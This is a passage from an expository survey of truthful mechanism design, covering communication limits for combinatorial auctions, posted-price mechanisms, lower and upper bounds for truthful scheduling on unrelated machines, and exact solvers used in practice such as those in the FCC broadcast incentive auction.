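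If the mechanism knew that the agent wanted the set S, it could ask the other agents how much they need it. In a truthful mechanism, however, the price of S cannot depend on whether the agent wants S, so the menu must contain a suitable price for every set the agent might want. Ron and colleagues prove that working out such a menu takes exponential communication. It follows from another part of Dobzinski's 2016 work that running the mechanism also takes exponential communication.

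Replacing the subadditive pair with one XOS agent removes the loss from dividing the remaining items, so the second ratio falls to 1 + x. Setting this equal to 1/x gives a ratio of (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618, the limit that Ron and colleagues prove for two agents that are each XOS or single-minded.

For many agents with general, subadditive, XOS or submodular valuations, nobody has proved a limit on deterministic truthful mechanisms beyond those that hold even when agents are honest. The gap between the best known mechanisms and the best algorithms is of order √m, up to logarithmic factors, and a better mechanism could in principle close it.

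### Honesty against any behaviour

So far, "truthful" has meant ex-post truthful, which requires honesty to be best for each agent as long as the others act honestly on some valuations, whatever those are. Dominant-strategy truthfulness is stronger because it requires honesty to be best however the others behave, even if no valuation could explain their behaviour.

Ex-post truthfulness and dominant-strategy truthfulness are the same when all agents submit sealed reports at once, but not when they act in turn. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák, 2022) gives the example of a second-price auction with public bids. Agent 1 bids first and values the item at 10. The others have decided to bid 9 if agent 1 bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 wins either way, but pays 9 after an honest bid and 0 after a bid of 11. Honesty is therefore not a dominant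 strategy, though the auction is still ex-post truthful because honest bidders would not act like this.

Any ex-post truthful mechanism becomes a dominant-strategy one if all agents first submit their full valuations without seeing each other's reports, but this can require exponentially more communication. When valuations are gross substitutes, for example, VCG is ex-post truthful and finds the exact optimum with polynomial communication. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that a dominant-strategy mechanism needs exponential communication to find that optimum, even with two agents.

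The loss can be small if one accepts a near-optimal allocation. For m identical items with diminishing returns, Dobzinski and colleagues give a dominant-strategy mechanism that achieves a ratio of 1 + ε with a number of value queries polynomial in n, log m and 1/ε. But for general valuations and different items, they show that deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms with polynomial communication cannot achieve a ratio of m^(1−ε).

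In October 2026, Qiu extended these limits. With 2^γ bits of communication, where γ lies between log m and m, deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms have a ratio of at least order

- m/γ for general valuations,
- (m/γ)^(1/5) for XOS valuations,
- (m/γ)^(1/7) for gross substitutes.

The results assume that honest agents never lose by taking part and that the mechanism never pays them. The first limit is tight, because agents in Qiu and Weinberg's block mechanism send all their values at once, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. Polynomial communication corresponds to γ of order log m. The loss then grows as a power of the number of items, even for gross substitutes, where ex-post truthfulness causes no loss.

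### Strategies that depend on the first message

An agent can make its later behaviour depend on what another agent sends first. The proofs use this obstacle, which also appears in the auction with public bids. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both want a special item, and the mechanism's ratio is good enough that if one of them values the item far more than the other, that agent must get it.

1. Some agent has to be the first to reveal anything. Call it agent 1. If its value for the item changes gradually, its first message must change at some point, say between values of 2 and 2.1. A value of 10 then leads to a message that differs from at least one of these two. Suppose it differs from the message for 2.
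2. Suppose agent 2 would send the same first message whether the item was worth 0.001 or 10,000 to it. It can then wait for agent 1's message before choosing how to continue. If it sees the message for 2, it acts as if its own value were 0.001. Otherwise it acts as if its value were 10,000.
3. Let agent 1's true value be 10. If it is honest, agent 2 gets the item and agent 1 gains nothing. If agent 1 acts throughout as if its value were 2, it wins the item and pays at most 2, because an agent with that value must not lose by taking part. It gains at least 8.

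Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy for agent 1. To prevent this, the mechanism must make agent 2 reveal something about its value for the special item in its first message, before it sees agent 1's. The same holds for every other agent.

Qiu uses this commitment to turn a good dominant-strategy mechanism into a good simultaneous protocol, then shows that no such protocol exists. In the hard cases, the agents form groups, and each agent has an exponentially long list of sets, only some of which it values. Only one position on the lists matters, and at that position exactly one agent in each group has a valuable set. The agents don't know which position it is, so a short message is unlikely to cover it, and the auctioneer can hardly do better than guess which member of each group to serve.

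With general valuations, an agent in these cases gets either its full value or nothing, so any gain means it received a valuable set. XOS and gross-substitutes agents can gain a little from a poor set, which makes the proof harder and the limits weaker.

These limits apply only to auctions with enormous numbers of items. For gross substitutes, the argument rules out ratios up to at most (m/γ)^(1/7)/800, so it rules out a ratio of 2 only when there are more than 10^22 items. For two agents with valuations in a subclass of gross substitutes, a separate proof by Qiu rules out a ratio of 1.0001 with polynomial communication, even if the mechanism chooses at random among dominant-strategy mechanisms.

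Qiu also gives a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism for two submodular agents with a ratio of (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. It was the first truthful mechanism with polynomial communication to achieve a ratio below 2 for two such agents. It allocates some items at random, then has both agents report how much each remaining item would add to the value of all the other items. The agent who reports the higher value for an item may buy it at the other's reported value, and each agent chooses their favourite set from the items they may buy. The prices lead to good allocations when valuations are nearly additive, and the random allocation protects welfare when they are not.

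### Posted prices

The most successful randomised mechanisms for many agents post a price for each item, and the agents arrive one by one and buy their favourite set from what is left. An agent's answer cannot change the prices it faces, so answering truthfully is a dominant strategy. The mechanism needs only one demand query per agent.

Feldman, Gravin and Lucier showed in 2015 that suitable posted prices guarantee half the expected optimal welfare when agents have XOS valuations drawn independently from known distributions. In the best allocation, the price list that determines each agent's value assigns a contribution to each of the agent's items. The posted price of item j is μ_j/2, where μ_j is the item's expected contribution. These expected contributions add up to the expected optimal welfare.

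Welfare is the sum of the seller's revenue and the agents' gains. If item j sells, it adds μ_j/2 to revenue. If it remains unsold, every agent had the chance to buy it. Each agent could have drawn imaginary values for the others from the known distributions, found the best allocation for that imaginary market, and bought whatever was still available from its own share. On average, the agents would together have gained at least μ_j − μ_j/2 = μ_j/2 from an unsold item j, and they gain at least as much by buying their favourite sets. Each item therefore contributes at least μ_j/2 to welfare on average, whether it sells or not.

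No rule that must serve agents in a fixed order can guarantee more, even if the agents are honest. Suppose the first agent values a single item at 1, and the second values it at 100 with probability 1% and at 0 otherwise. Selling to the first agent yields 1, and waiting for the second also yields 1 on average. Someone who knew both values in advance would average 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

Prices based on averages are hard to learn from data. A value of a million that occurs once in a million markets adds 1 to the average, but a sample will almost never contain it. In 2024, Dütting, Kesselheim and colleagues therefore proposed setting prices so that each item sells with probability one half. They achieved a ratio of 2 + ε using data from polynomially many past markets, but their method for finding the prices takes exponential time.

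In October 2026, Rubinstein and Singla achieved the same ratio in polynomial time, using a number of samples that grows only as log log m for fixed ε. They choose the prices at random and require only that each item sells about half the time on average at those prices. Each sample is very informative because, if the other prices stay fixed, an item sells below some critical price and not above it, so one past market shows whether the item would have sold at each possible price.

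Posted prices also work when nothing is known about the agents. The mechanism can put the agents in random order and sometimes offer all the items as a single bundle, in case one agent accounts for most of the value. For XOS agents, universally truthful mechanisms have achieved these ratios. The last column uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constant factors.

| Year | Ratio of order | With a million items |
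|---|---|---|
| 2006 | (log m)² | 397 |
| 2007 | log m × log log m | 86 |
| 2012 | log m | 20 |
| 2016 | √(log m) | 4.5 |
| 2019 | (log log m)³ | 80 |
| 2021 | (log log m)² | 19 |
| 2026 | log log m | 4.3 |

The 2019 and 2021 ratios beat the 2016 ratio only when m is astronomically large. By this rough measure, Rubinstein and Singla's ratio is the first to beat it for a realistic number of items, though only slightly at a million. Whether a constant ratio is possible remains open.

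For general valuations, a randomised dominant-strategy mechanism from 2006 achieves a ratio of order √m, which matches the best algorithm. Lavi and Swamy's conversion gives the same ratio with truthfulness in expectation. Deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms cannot achieve a ratio better than order m/log m, so random choices provably help. The randomised mechanisms' guarantee holds only on average. An ordinary algorithm can run several times and keep the best result, but a mechanism that did this might no longer be truthful.

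The table below compares the best known ratios for many agents with polynomial communication. Ratios that grow with m are given up to constant factors. The ex-post limits are the same as those for honest agents. The limit for gross substitutes also applies to submodular valuations, which include gross substitutes, and the limit for XOS also applies to subadditive valuations, which include XOS.

| Valuations | Algorithm, honest agents | Randomised truthful | Deterministic truthful | Limit for deterministic, ex-post | Limit for deterministic, dominant-strategy |
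|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 (ex-post) | 1 (ex-post); √(m/log m) (dominant-strategy) | 1 | (m/log m)^(1/7) |
| Submodular | Just under 1.58 | log log m | √(m/log m) | 1.23 | (m/log m)^(1/7) |
| XOS | 1.58 | log log m | √(m/log m) | 1.58 | (m/log m)^(1/5) |
| Subadditive | 2 | (log log m)³ | √(m/log m) | 2 | (m/log m)^(1/5) |
| General | √m | √m | m/log m | About √m | m/log m |

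## Truthful scheduling on unrelated machines

The VCG mechanism is still truthful when the goal is a short makespan, but its schedule can be very poor because it minimises total work, regardless of how evenly the agents share it. When an agent's time for a set of tasks is the sum of its times for each task, VCG is the MinWork rule, which gives each task to its fastest agent.

A schedule that minimizes total work gives each task to the fastest agent. If agent 1 is slightly faster than the others at each of n equal tasks, it gets them all, and the makespan is almost n times the optimum, the worst possible ratio for such a schedule. In 1999, Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below n.

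The conjecture concerns only incentives, and the lower bounds below hold even for a mechanism that can solve NP-hard problems instantly. If such a mechanism knew the agents' times, it would find the best schedule and achieve a ratio of 1, while polynomial-time algorithms that know the times achieve a ratio of 2. Any ratio above 1 in these bounds therefore results from requiring truthfulness. This requirement does not worsen the ratio for related machines, which differ only in speed. On unrelated machines, each agent has a separate private processing time for every task.

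### A lower bound of 2

Nisan and Ronen proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism has a ratio below 2. The proof relies on weak monotonicity, which takes a simple form when task times add up. Suppose one agent changes its reported times from t_j to t′_j while the other reports stay fixed. Let a_j be 1 if the agent had task j before the change and 0 if not, and let a′_j be the same for after the change. Then

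Σ_j (t′_j − t_j)(a′_j − a_j) ≤ 0.

Take two agents and four tasks, each of which takes either agent 1 hour. Suppose the mechanism gives A and B to agent 1, and C and D to agent 2. Now change agent 1's times:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Task D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, before | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1, after | ε | ε | 1 + ε | 1 + ε |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If agent 1 lost task A, the sum would change by (ε − 1) × (−1) = 1 − ε. If it gained task C, the sum would change by ε × 1 = ε. Every change in the allocation adds a positive amount, and the sum cannot be positive, so the allocation stays the same. Agent 2 still does C and D, which takes 2 hours. The best schedule now moves C to agent 1 and finishes in 1 + 3ε hours, so the ratio approaches 2 as ε shrinks.

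The argument works however the mechanism divides the four tasks. One agent always gets at least two, and it keeps all of its tasks after the same change to the other agent's times. If it has three, Nisan and Ronen also reduce its time for one of them to almost zero, leaving two hours of work that the agents could have split. With more than two agents, the proof makes the others so slow that they can be ignored.

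MinWork has a ratio of 2 for two agents, so the bound is tight there. Larger bounds need at least three agents that compete for tasks, and weak monotonicity then constrains the allocation less: it determines which of the changed tasks go to the agent whose report changed, but the remaining tasks can still move among the other agents.

### From 2 to n

Nisan and Ronen proved their conjecture for mechanisms that price every task separately, so that an agent's payment for a set of tasks is the sum of the payments for each. Suppose there are n agents and n² tasks, and each task takes any agent 1 hour. Some agent gets at least n tasks; say it gets exactly n. Now suppose this agent needs slightly less than 1 hour for each of these n tasks and almost no time for any other task. The prices it faces have not changed, and each of its n tasks still pays at least 1, so it keeps them all and works for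 almost n hours. The best schedule spreads the n tasks over the n agents and takes about 1 hour.

A general mechanism can pay less for two tasks together than for the two separately, so an agent with many tasks would rather give some up. For over 20 years, nobody could show that such discounts do not help. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) recount in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* that the lower bound for general mechanisms rose in 2007 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 and then to (3 + √5)/2 ≈ 2.62. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) raised it to 2.75, and Dobzinski and Shaulker raised it to 3 the same year.

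*On the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2020) gave the first bound that grows with the number of agents n, 1 + √(n − 1). This bound exceeds 3 only when there are more than five agents, and it is about 10.9 for 100 agents. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács then proved that the tight bound is n in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). The *Journal of the ACM* published the proof in 2026.

The proof uses tasks that only two agents can do in a reasonable time. If we draw the agents as points, each such task is a line between its two agents. Giving the task to anyone else would ruin the approximation ratio, so it can only move between those two.

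The hard cases are stars, in which one agent, the root, shares one task with each of the other n − 1 agents, the leaves. Suppose each leaf needs 1 hour for its task. By weak monotonicity, each task has a threshold. The root gets the task if its time for that task is below the threshold, and the leaf gets it if the root's time is above.

Under MinWork, every threshold is 1 hour. A root that needs slightly less than 1 hour for each shared task gets all of them and works for almost n − 1 hours, although the leaves could finish them in 1 hour. The proof then adds a 1-hour task that only the root can do. The root now works for almost n hours, while the best schedule still takes 1 hour, so the ratio approaches n.

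Other mechanisms may favour some agents over others, so Christodoulou and colleagues have to find a bad star for each mechanism. The star needs two properties:

1. The root's thresholds add up to at least n − 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that agent i gets the task it shares with agent j whenever its time is below *a* times j's time. Agent j then gets it whenever its own time is below 1/*a* times i's. The sum *a* + 1/*a* is never less than 2, so the thresholds average at least 1 over all pairs and both roles, and some root has a total of at least n − 1.
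2. The root keeps every shared task when its times rise to just below all the thresholds at once. This is not automatic, because each threshold applies while the root's other shared tasks take it no time. A mechanism might take tasks away from a root that has become slow at several of them.

To obtain the second property, Christodoulou and colleagues put a very large number of parallel tasks between each pair of agents. They prove that it is then possible to pick a task for each leaf so that the root keeps all the picked tasks. Weak monotonicity limits how the root's set of tasks can change when its processing times change. It also allows the root's own task to be added at the end of the proof without affecting the others.

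### Coin tosses

Random choices help a little. Suppose two agents each need 1 hour for either of two tasks. A deterministic mechanism that breaks ties in favour of agent 1 gives that agent both tasks, so the work takes 2 hours. If a randomized mechanism tosses a coin for each task, the work takes 2 hours half the time and 1 hour otherwise, an average of 1.5 hours.

Nisan and Ronen turned this idea into a mechanism for two agents with an approximation ratio of 7/4. For each task, a coin toss picks a favoured agent, which gets the task unless its reported time is more than 4/3 of the other's. If the favoured agent gets the task, the mechanism pays it 4/3 of the other's reported time. Otherwise the other agent gets the task and is paid 3/4 of the favoured agent's reported time. Neither agent can change its own price, even if it knows the results of the coin tosses, so the mechanism is universally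 truthful.

For n agents, later universally truthful mechanisms achieved ratios of 0.875n and then about 0.837n. In 2008, Lu and Yu gave a mechanism that is truthful in expectation and has a ratio of (n + 5)/2. The best lower bound for either kind of mechanism was only 2 − 1/n, which left open whether a randomized mechanism could achieve the same constant ratio for every number of agents.

In September 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved a lower bound of about 0.086(n − 1) in *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*. It applies to universally truthful mechanisms that choose from a finite or countable list of deterministic ones. The bound grows linearly in n, but it improves on 2 − 1/n only for 24 or more agents. Two months later, three papers proved a lower bound of (n + 1)/2 for all mechanisms that are truthful in expectation: Li's *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation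 Scheduling*, a paper by Wang, Xu and Zhang, and *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues. This bound also covers universally truthful mechanisms, since they are truthful in expectation.

### Half of every shared task

The bound is easier to prove for fractional mechanisms, which can split a task among several agents. An agent that does 30% of a 10-hour task works on it for 3 hours. Any random mechanism can be turned into a fractional one by giving each agent a share of each task equal to its probability of getting that task. Each agent's work and payment then equal their expected values under the random mechanism, so truthfulness in expectation becomes ordinary truthfulness. The makespan is no larger than the random mechanism's expected makespan, because the largest expected load is at most the expected largest load. A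 lower bound for fractional mechanisms, measured against the best schedule with whole tasks, therefore also applies to random mechanisms.

Consider a star in which the root shares a 1-hour task with each of the n − 1 leaves and has a 1-hour task of its own. The best schedule takes 1 hour. Suppose the mechanism treats all agents alike and decides on each task without looking at the others. For a task that two agents can do equally fast, it has no reason to prefer either, so the root does half of each shared task. Its expected load is

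1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2.

With 10 agents, this is 5.5 hours. Favouring some agents does not help the mechanism, because the two agents' shares of each task add up to 1 and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of agents. Some agent would therefore receive at least (n − 1)/2 tasks in total as the root of a star.

Researchers had already done the calculation for mechanisms that treat each task separately. A general mechanism can look at all the tasks, recognise the root and give the shared tasks to the leaves. The new proofs show that a truthful mechanism cannot make good use of this information if its guarantee must hold for any number of tasks.

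All three proofs begin by adding tasks that some agent can do in no time. These do not affect the best makespan, and averaging over many ways to add them produces a mechanism with the same guarantee in which such tasks no longer influence the others. Li and Wang, Xu and Zhang then consider the joint effect of a group of tasks, which is the part of the allocation that depends on all of them together and cannot be attributed to any smaller group. Each task must be fully assigned, so the changes in the agents' shares of it must cancel out. After a transformation, this gives one equation per task, with one unknown per agent. When a group contains at least n tasks, the equations force all the unknowns to be zero, so effects of groups that large disappear.

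With three agents, this leaves only effects between pairs of tasks. Li writes an agent's chance of getting a task as its chance when the task is alone, plus a correction for each other task present. If these corrections averaged 0.01 over tasks drawn at random, more than 100 extra tasks would push the probability above 1. The average must therefore be zero whatever range of times the extra tasks come from, which is possible only if the corrections are all zero. With more than three agents, the average chance is a polynomial in the number of extra tasks, and a polynomial that always stays between 0 and 1 is constant. The mechanism must therefore treat each task in the star as if it were alone.

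Anastasiadis and colleagues reach the same conclusion by putting ℓ parallel tasks between each pair of agents. They show that the root's incentives for parallel tasks are independent, although its tasks with different leaves may still interact. The root then keeps at least a fraction (1 − 1/ℓ)^(n−2) of the (n − 1)/2 shared tasks. With 10 agents and 1,000 parallel tasks per pair, that fraction is more than 99%, and the lower bound is about 5.46 instead of 5.5.

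Wang, Xu and Zhang use a star and split each 1-hour task into many tiny ones, each of which is present with a small probability ρ. When ρ is so small that two tiny tasks rarely appear together, the expected optimum is about nρ hours. The root's expected load is about (n + 1)ρ/2, because it does all of its own tasks and, on average, half of the shared ones. Once many tasks appear, the best schedule can spread them over all the agents, and the expected optimum is only about ρ. The root's expected load is a polynomial in ρ whose degree is below n, however many tiny tasks there are. Such a polynomial cannot change slope quickly enough to follow the optimum, so the load stays close to (n + 1)ρ/2 and the ratio approaches (n + 1)/2.

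### Reaching the limit

A 2007 fractional mechanism by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács achieves an approximation ratio of exactly (n + 1)/2 for n agents. It divides each task in proportion to 1/t², where t is an agent's time for the task. If two agents need 1 and 2 hours, the faster one does 80% of the task and the slower one 20%.

To see why the ratio holds, compare any agent i with the agent s that does the task in the best schedule. Agent i's work on the task is at most

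t_i × t_s²/(t_i² + t_s²) = t_s × t_i t_s/(t_i² + t_s²) ≤ t_s/2,

because the product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares. The tasks that each other agent does in the best schedule therefore add at most half the optimal makespan to agent i's load. Its own tasks in that schedule add at most the whole makespan, for a total of 1 + (n − 1)/2.

An agent's share of a task shrinks as its reported time for that task grows and does not depend on its reports for other tasks, so suitable payments make the rule truthful. These payments can be more than double the time worked. For example, if two agents each need 1 hour for a task, each does half of it and receives 1/2 + π/4 ≈ 1.29 for half an hour of work.

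When tasks cannot be split, each agent's share of a task becomes its probability of getting that task, and some draws may overload an agent. The designer can reduce this risk by correlating the draws. In the example with two 1-hour tasks and two agents, the work takes 1.5 hours on average if a separate coin toss assigns each task, but always 1 hour if each agent gets one task and a single toss decides which. Each agent still gets each task with probability one half, so its expected work, payment and incentives are the same under both methods.

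Li applies this idea to a version of the inverse-square rule that excludes agents that need more than twice the shortest time for a task. The slot method of Shmoys and Tardos turns the shares into whole tasks and keeps any agent's load from varying by more than its longest possible task. Let θ_i be the probability that agent i finishes last, and let s be the square root of Σ θ_i². The expected makespan is then at most

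1/2 + (n/2)s + 2(1 − s²)

times the optimum. If the same agent always finishes last, s = 1 and the bound is (n + 1)/2. If the last finisher varies, the middle term falls and the last term rises, but for eight or more agents the total never exceeds (n + 1)/2. A finer estimate gives the same result for seven.

| Agents | Lower bound for truthfulness in expectation | Ratio achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.506 | 1.506 |
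| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.28 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 3.63 |
| 7 or more | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

With two agents, a fractional mechanism achieves a ratio of 1.5, so having to keep tasks whole raises the ratio by about 0.006. Kuryatnikova and Vera had already shown that the best ratio for two tasks lies between 1.5059953 and 1.5059964 within a restricted class of mechanisms. Li showed that, without that restriction, the best ratio is about 1.5059957 for any number of tasks. The mechanism for three agents uses the same random numbers for all the tasks, and the proof of its ratio relies partly on a computer check of 90,791 ranges of processing times in exact arithmetic.

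For four or more agents, Li's mechanism runs in expected polynomial time. With seven or more agents, limiting computing time therefore causes no loss beyond that caused by truthfulness in expectation. For two and three agents, polynomial-time versions achieve essentially the same ratios to within any chosen factor 1 + ε.

Universal truthfulness needs a different method, because honesty must remain best after the coin tosses. Anastasiadis and colleagues draw a random weight for each agent and task from an exponential distribution, multiply it by the square of the agent's time, and give the task to the agent with the lowest result. They also exclude agents that need more than twice the shortest time. Once the weights are fixed, a shorter time never loses an agent a task, so the mechanism can pay each winner the longest time at which it would still have won. The probabilities are the same as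 under Li's rule, but tasks are assigned independently, so the loads vary more. The ratio is at most

(n + 1)/2 + 2√(n ln n) + 2.

With 100 agents, this bound is about 95, only slightly below the deterministic bound of 100. It improves on the older bound of 0.837n only when there are more than about 200 agents. With 10,000 agents, it is about 0.56n.

| Type of mechanism | Ratio achieved | Lower bound with unlimited computing time |
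|---|---|---|
| Known times, no incentives | 1 | 1 |
| Deterministic truthful | n | n |
| Universally truthful | n/2 + O(√(n log n)) | (n + 1)/2 |
| Truthful in expectation, n ≥ 7 | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |
| Truthful fractional | (n + 1)/2 | (n + 1)/2 |

### The role of AI models in the proofs

All three November papers describe help from AI models. Li writes that ChatGPT discovered the main proof, and that the human author checked and revised the proofs and takes responsibility for them.

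Anastasiadis and colleagues wrote their September paper without AI. They say the stronger results grew out of that paper through long discussions with AI models, mainly ChatGPT 6, which helped develop and check the proof and contributed to the text and figures. Claude Opus 5.5 helped merge and edit the manuscript. The new proof keeps the earlier paper's star and its way of choosing the root, but replaces several of the main steps.

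Wang, Xu and Zhang report that GPT-6 Astra helped with the proofs and the writing, and that the understanding of the problem and the choice of key insights were their own.

### Known distributions

A weaker version of the problem assumes known distributions of the agents' times and requires only Bayesian truthfulness and a short makespan on average. Even then, Mu'alem (2026) proves in *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling* that with two agents, the expected makespan of the best Bayesian truthful mechanism can approach 4/3 times the optimum.

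In a version of Mu'alem's example, agent 1 has one of two rows of times, with equal probability:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, first case | 1 | 0.1 |
| Agent 1, second case | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 20 or 40, equally likely |

In the first case, agent 1 should do both tasks, which takes 1.1 hours. In the second, agent 2 should do A and agent 1 should do B, which takes 2 hours. The average is 1.55 hours. But agent 1 would then lose task A when it became slightly faster at A, and keep B, which violates weak monotonicity.

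A truthful mechanism could give A to agent 2 in both cases, which takes 2 hours. It could also give both tasks to agent 1 in both cases, which takes 1.1 or 2.9 hours, again an average of 2. Mu'alem shows that no Bayesian truthful mechanism does better, even with random choices. The ratio is 2/1.55 ≈ 1.29, and it approaches 4/3 as 0.1 shrinks and the other times are adjusted to match. In another two-agent example, the best deterministic Bayesian mechanism is worse than the best randomized one by a factor of at least 8/7 in the limit.

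MinWork does much better on average if no agent tends to be faster than the others. Giannakopoulos and Kyropoulou assumed that all times are independent and that each task's time has the same distribution for every agent. Each agent is then equally likely to be the fastest for a given task, so MinWork distributes the tasks like balls thrown at random into n bins. Its expected makespan is within a factor of order log n/log log n of the optimum. This gain depends on the symmetry between agents. In the bad case for VCG, agent 1 is always slightly faster than the others and gets every task.

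More competition can remove the loss. Mu'alem adds copies of the agents, with times drawn from the same distribution, and runs MinWork on the enlarged group. If tasks rarely go to the same agent, on the order of n/ε copies per agent bring the expected makespan within a factor 1 + ε of the original optimum. This comparison favors MinWork, because the optimum is computed without the extra agents.

### Restricted times and extra information

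Restricting the possible times also helps, without any assumption about probabilities. If every task takes an agent either a low or a high time, and these two values are public and the same for all tasks, Lavi and Swamy's deterministic truthful mechanism achieves a ratio of 2 for any number of agents. They also proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism achieves a ratio below 11/10 in this setting. Each agent still has private information about every task, so the large loss in the general problem depends on how far the private times can vary, not only on how many there are.

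Another restriction allows only two agents to do each task. This alone does not avoid the lower bounds, because the star instances used to prove them also satisfy the restriction. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács found better mechanisms for some patterns of agents and tasks, including certain graphs without parallel tasks.

*Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* describes a deterministic mechanism by Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Tan that receives a prediction of all the agents' processing times. Its approximation ratio is constant if the prediction is accurate, and of order n however wrong the prediction is. Predicting only the best allocation requires much less information, but the known guarantee against errors then weakens to order n².

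A mechanism can avoid the loss entirely if it can observe how long each task actually took before it pays. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism with verification reimburses each agent for the time it actually worked and adds a bonus that falls as the makespan rises. The reimbursement cancels the agent's cost, so the agent gains only from a shorter makespan and has an incentive to report honestly and work at full speed. The mechanism then uses the best schedule, so its ratio is 1.

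Finding the optimal schedule takes exponential time in general, and replacing it with an approximation can make the mechanism untruthful, as with VCG. For a restricted version of the problem, Nisan and Ronen give a polynomial-time mechanism with verification that achieves an approximation ratio of 1 + ε. Verification also requires that agents cannot hide how long a task took, although they may deliberately work slowly.

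## How allocation problems are solved in practice

Auctioneers, robot operators and computing platforms rarely face the worst cases behind the hardness theorems. Software can find exact solutions to some NP-hard allocation problems with thousands of variables, but it can fail to solve larger problems from the same application even after days of computing.

### Exact search

Branch and bound finds the best allocation without checking every one. For winner determination, each bid gets a variable that is 1 if the bid wins and 0 if it loses, and each task gets a constraint that lets at most one winning bid contain it. Letting the variables take fractional values gives a linear program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the value of the best allocation.

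When the solution contains fractions, the search picks a bid and splits the problem into two branches, one where the bid wins and one where it loses. It discards a branch once its upper bound is no better than the best valid allocation found so far.

Suppose there are four bids: 10 for tasks A and B, 9 for B and C, 8 for A and C, and 3 for C alone. The linear program accepts half of each of the first three, for a total of 13.5. The search then branches on the bid of 9. If it wins, no other bid can, and the total is 9. If it loses, the linear program accepts the bids of 10 and 3 in full, for a total of 13, which is the optimum. The search solves three linear programs instead of comparing all 16 combinations of bids.

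The method is fast when the upper bounds are close to the true optimum, because most branches then end early. When the bounds are loose, the number of branches can double with every decision. Procurement auctions are often easy to solve this way. Tuomas Sandholm reported in 2007 that his company had used tree search to clear $35 billion of purchases in combinatorial auctions.

Exact search can assign television stations to channels optimally within a region, but the national problem can be too large. Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*, looked for the most valuable set of stations that could broadcast without interfering with one another. For 218 stations around New York, the integer program had 2,465 variables and 78,717 constraints, and the commercial solver CPLEX found the optimum. The study's 80 simulated auctions took more than five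 years of processor time, most of it for the 20 that used VCG, which requires another optimization for each winner. For the whole country, several days of computing were not enough to find the optimum.

Allowing fractional assignments makes this problem look far easier than it is. To keep two stations off clashing channels, the program requires the two corresponding variables to add up to at most 1. If every station has at least two possible channels, giving each station half of one channel and half of another satisfies all these constraints, however crowded the region is. The first upper bound is therefore the same as if every station fitted, and the solver has to find the conflicts by branching or adding stronger constraints.

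### The broadcast incentive auction

In 2016–17, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved part of the radio spectrum from television to wireless internet. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes the sale as a double auction in which the FCC bought licences from broadcasters through a reverse auction and sold the freed spectrum through a forward auction. The sale raised $19.8 billion, of which $10.05 billion went to 175 broadcasters, and cleared 14 channels.

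Stations that did not sell kept the right to broadcast, but the FCC could move them to other channels. Before lowering a station's price, the FCC had to know whether that station would fit into the remaining channels alongside all those that had already declined to sell. This question is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. It includes as a special case graph colouring, the problem of giving each point in a graph one of k colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Stations are the points, channels are the colours, and edges join stations that would interfere.

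The reverse auction used a descending clock. Each station received a high opening price and could either accept it or leave the auction and stay on air. The auctioneer went through the remaining stations repeatedly. If a station still fitted alongside those that had left, its price fell and it could again accept or leave. If it no longer fitted, its price froze and the FCC bought its licence at that price.

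Suppose one channel is left for three stations. Station B interferes with both A and C, which do not interfere with each other. Staying on air is worth 4 to A, 7 to B and 5 to C, so the best plan is to buy out B and keep A and C on air. If the FCC lowers its offers to all three stations together, B leaves the auction first, at 7, and stays on air. A and C then no longer fit on the channel, and the FCC buys both at 7 each. If B's offer is always 1.5 times the others', C leaves first, at 5, and B's price freezes at 7.50 because B no longer fits. A later leaves at 4, and the FCC buys only B.

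| | Equal prices | Higher price for B | VCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations bought | A and C | B | B |
| Value lost | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Amount paid | 14 | 7.50 | 9 |

The FCC did set different opening prices, with higher ones for stations that served more people or interfered with more other stations.

Honest bidding is simple under this rule. An owner with one station only has to compare the current price with the value of staying on air, without predicting what others will do. Accepting a price below that value risks a sale at a loss, and leaving while the price is above it gives up a possible profit. An owner of several stations may still gain by withdrawing one early, since this can freeze the prices of the others at a higher level.

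The rule also tolerates a solver that sometimes fails. If a check runs out of time, the auction proceeds as if the station did not fit. *Assessing Economic Outcomes in Simulated Reverse Clock Auctions for Radio Spectrum* (2017) points out that the FCC then buys a station it did not need or pays more than necessary. But the check doesn't use the station's own value, so a failure gives its owner no reason to lie. Under VCG, an inexact solution can give bidders a reason to lie.

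### A solver with a time limit

Newman and colleagues expected tens of thousands of these checks in one auction. The checks had to run one after another because each result affects the next check, and the schedule left at most a few minutes for each.

The FCC's solver, SATFC, translates the question into a logical formula in which each true-or-false variable represents assigning a particular station to a particular channel. The formula's conditions require that each station get a channel and that no two stations use a forbidden combination. With all 2,990 US and Canadian stations and channels up to 36, the formula has 73,187 variables and about 2.9 million conditions.

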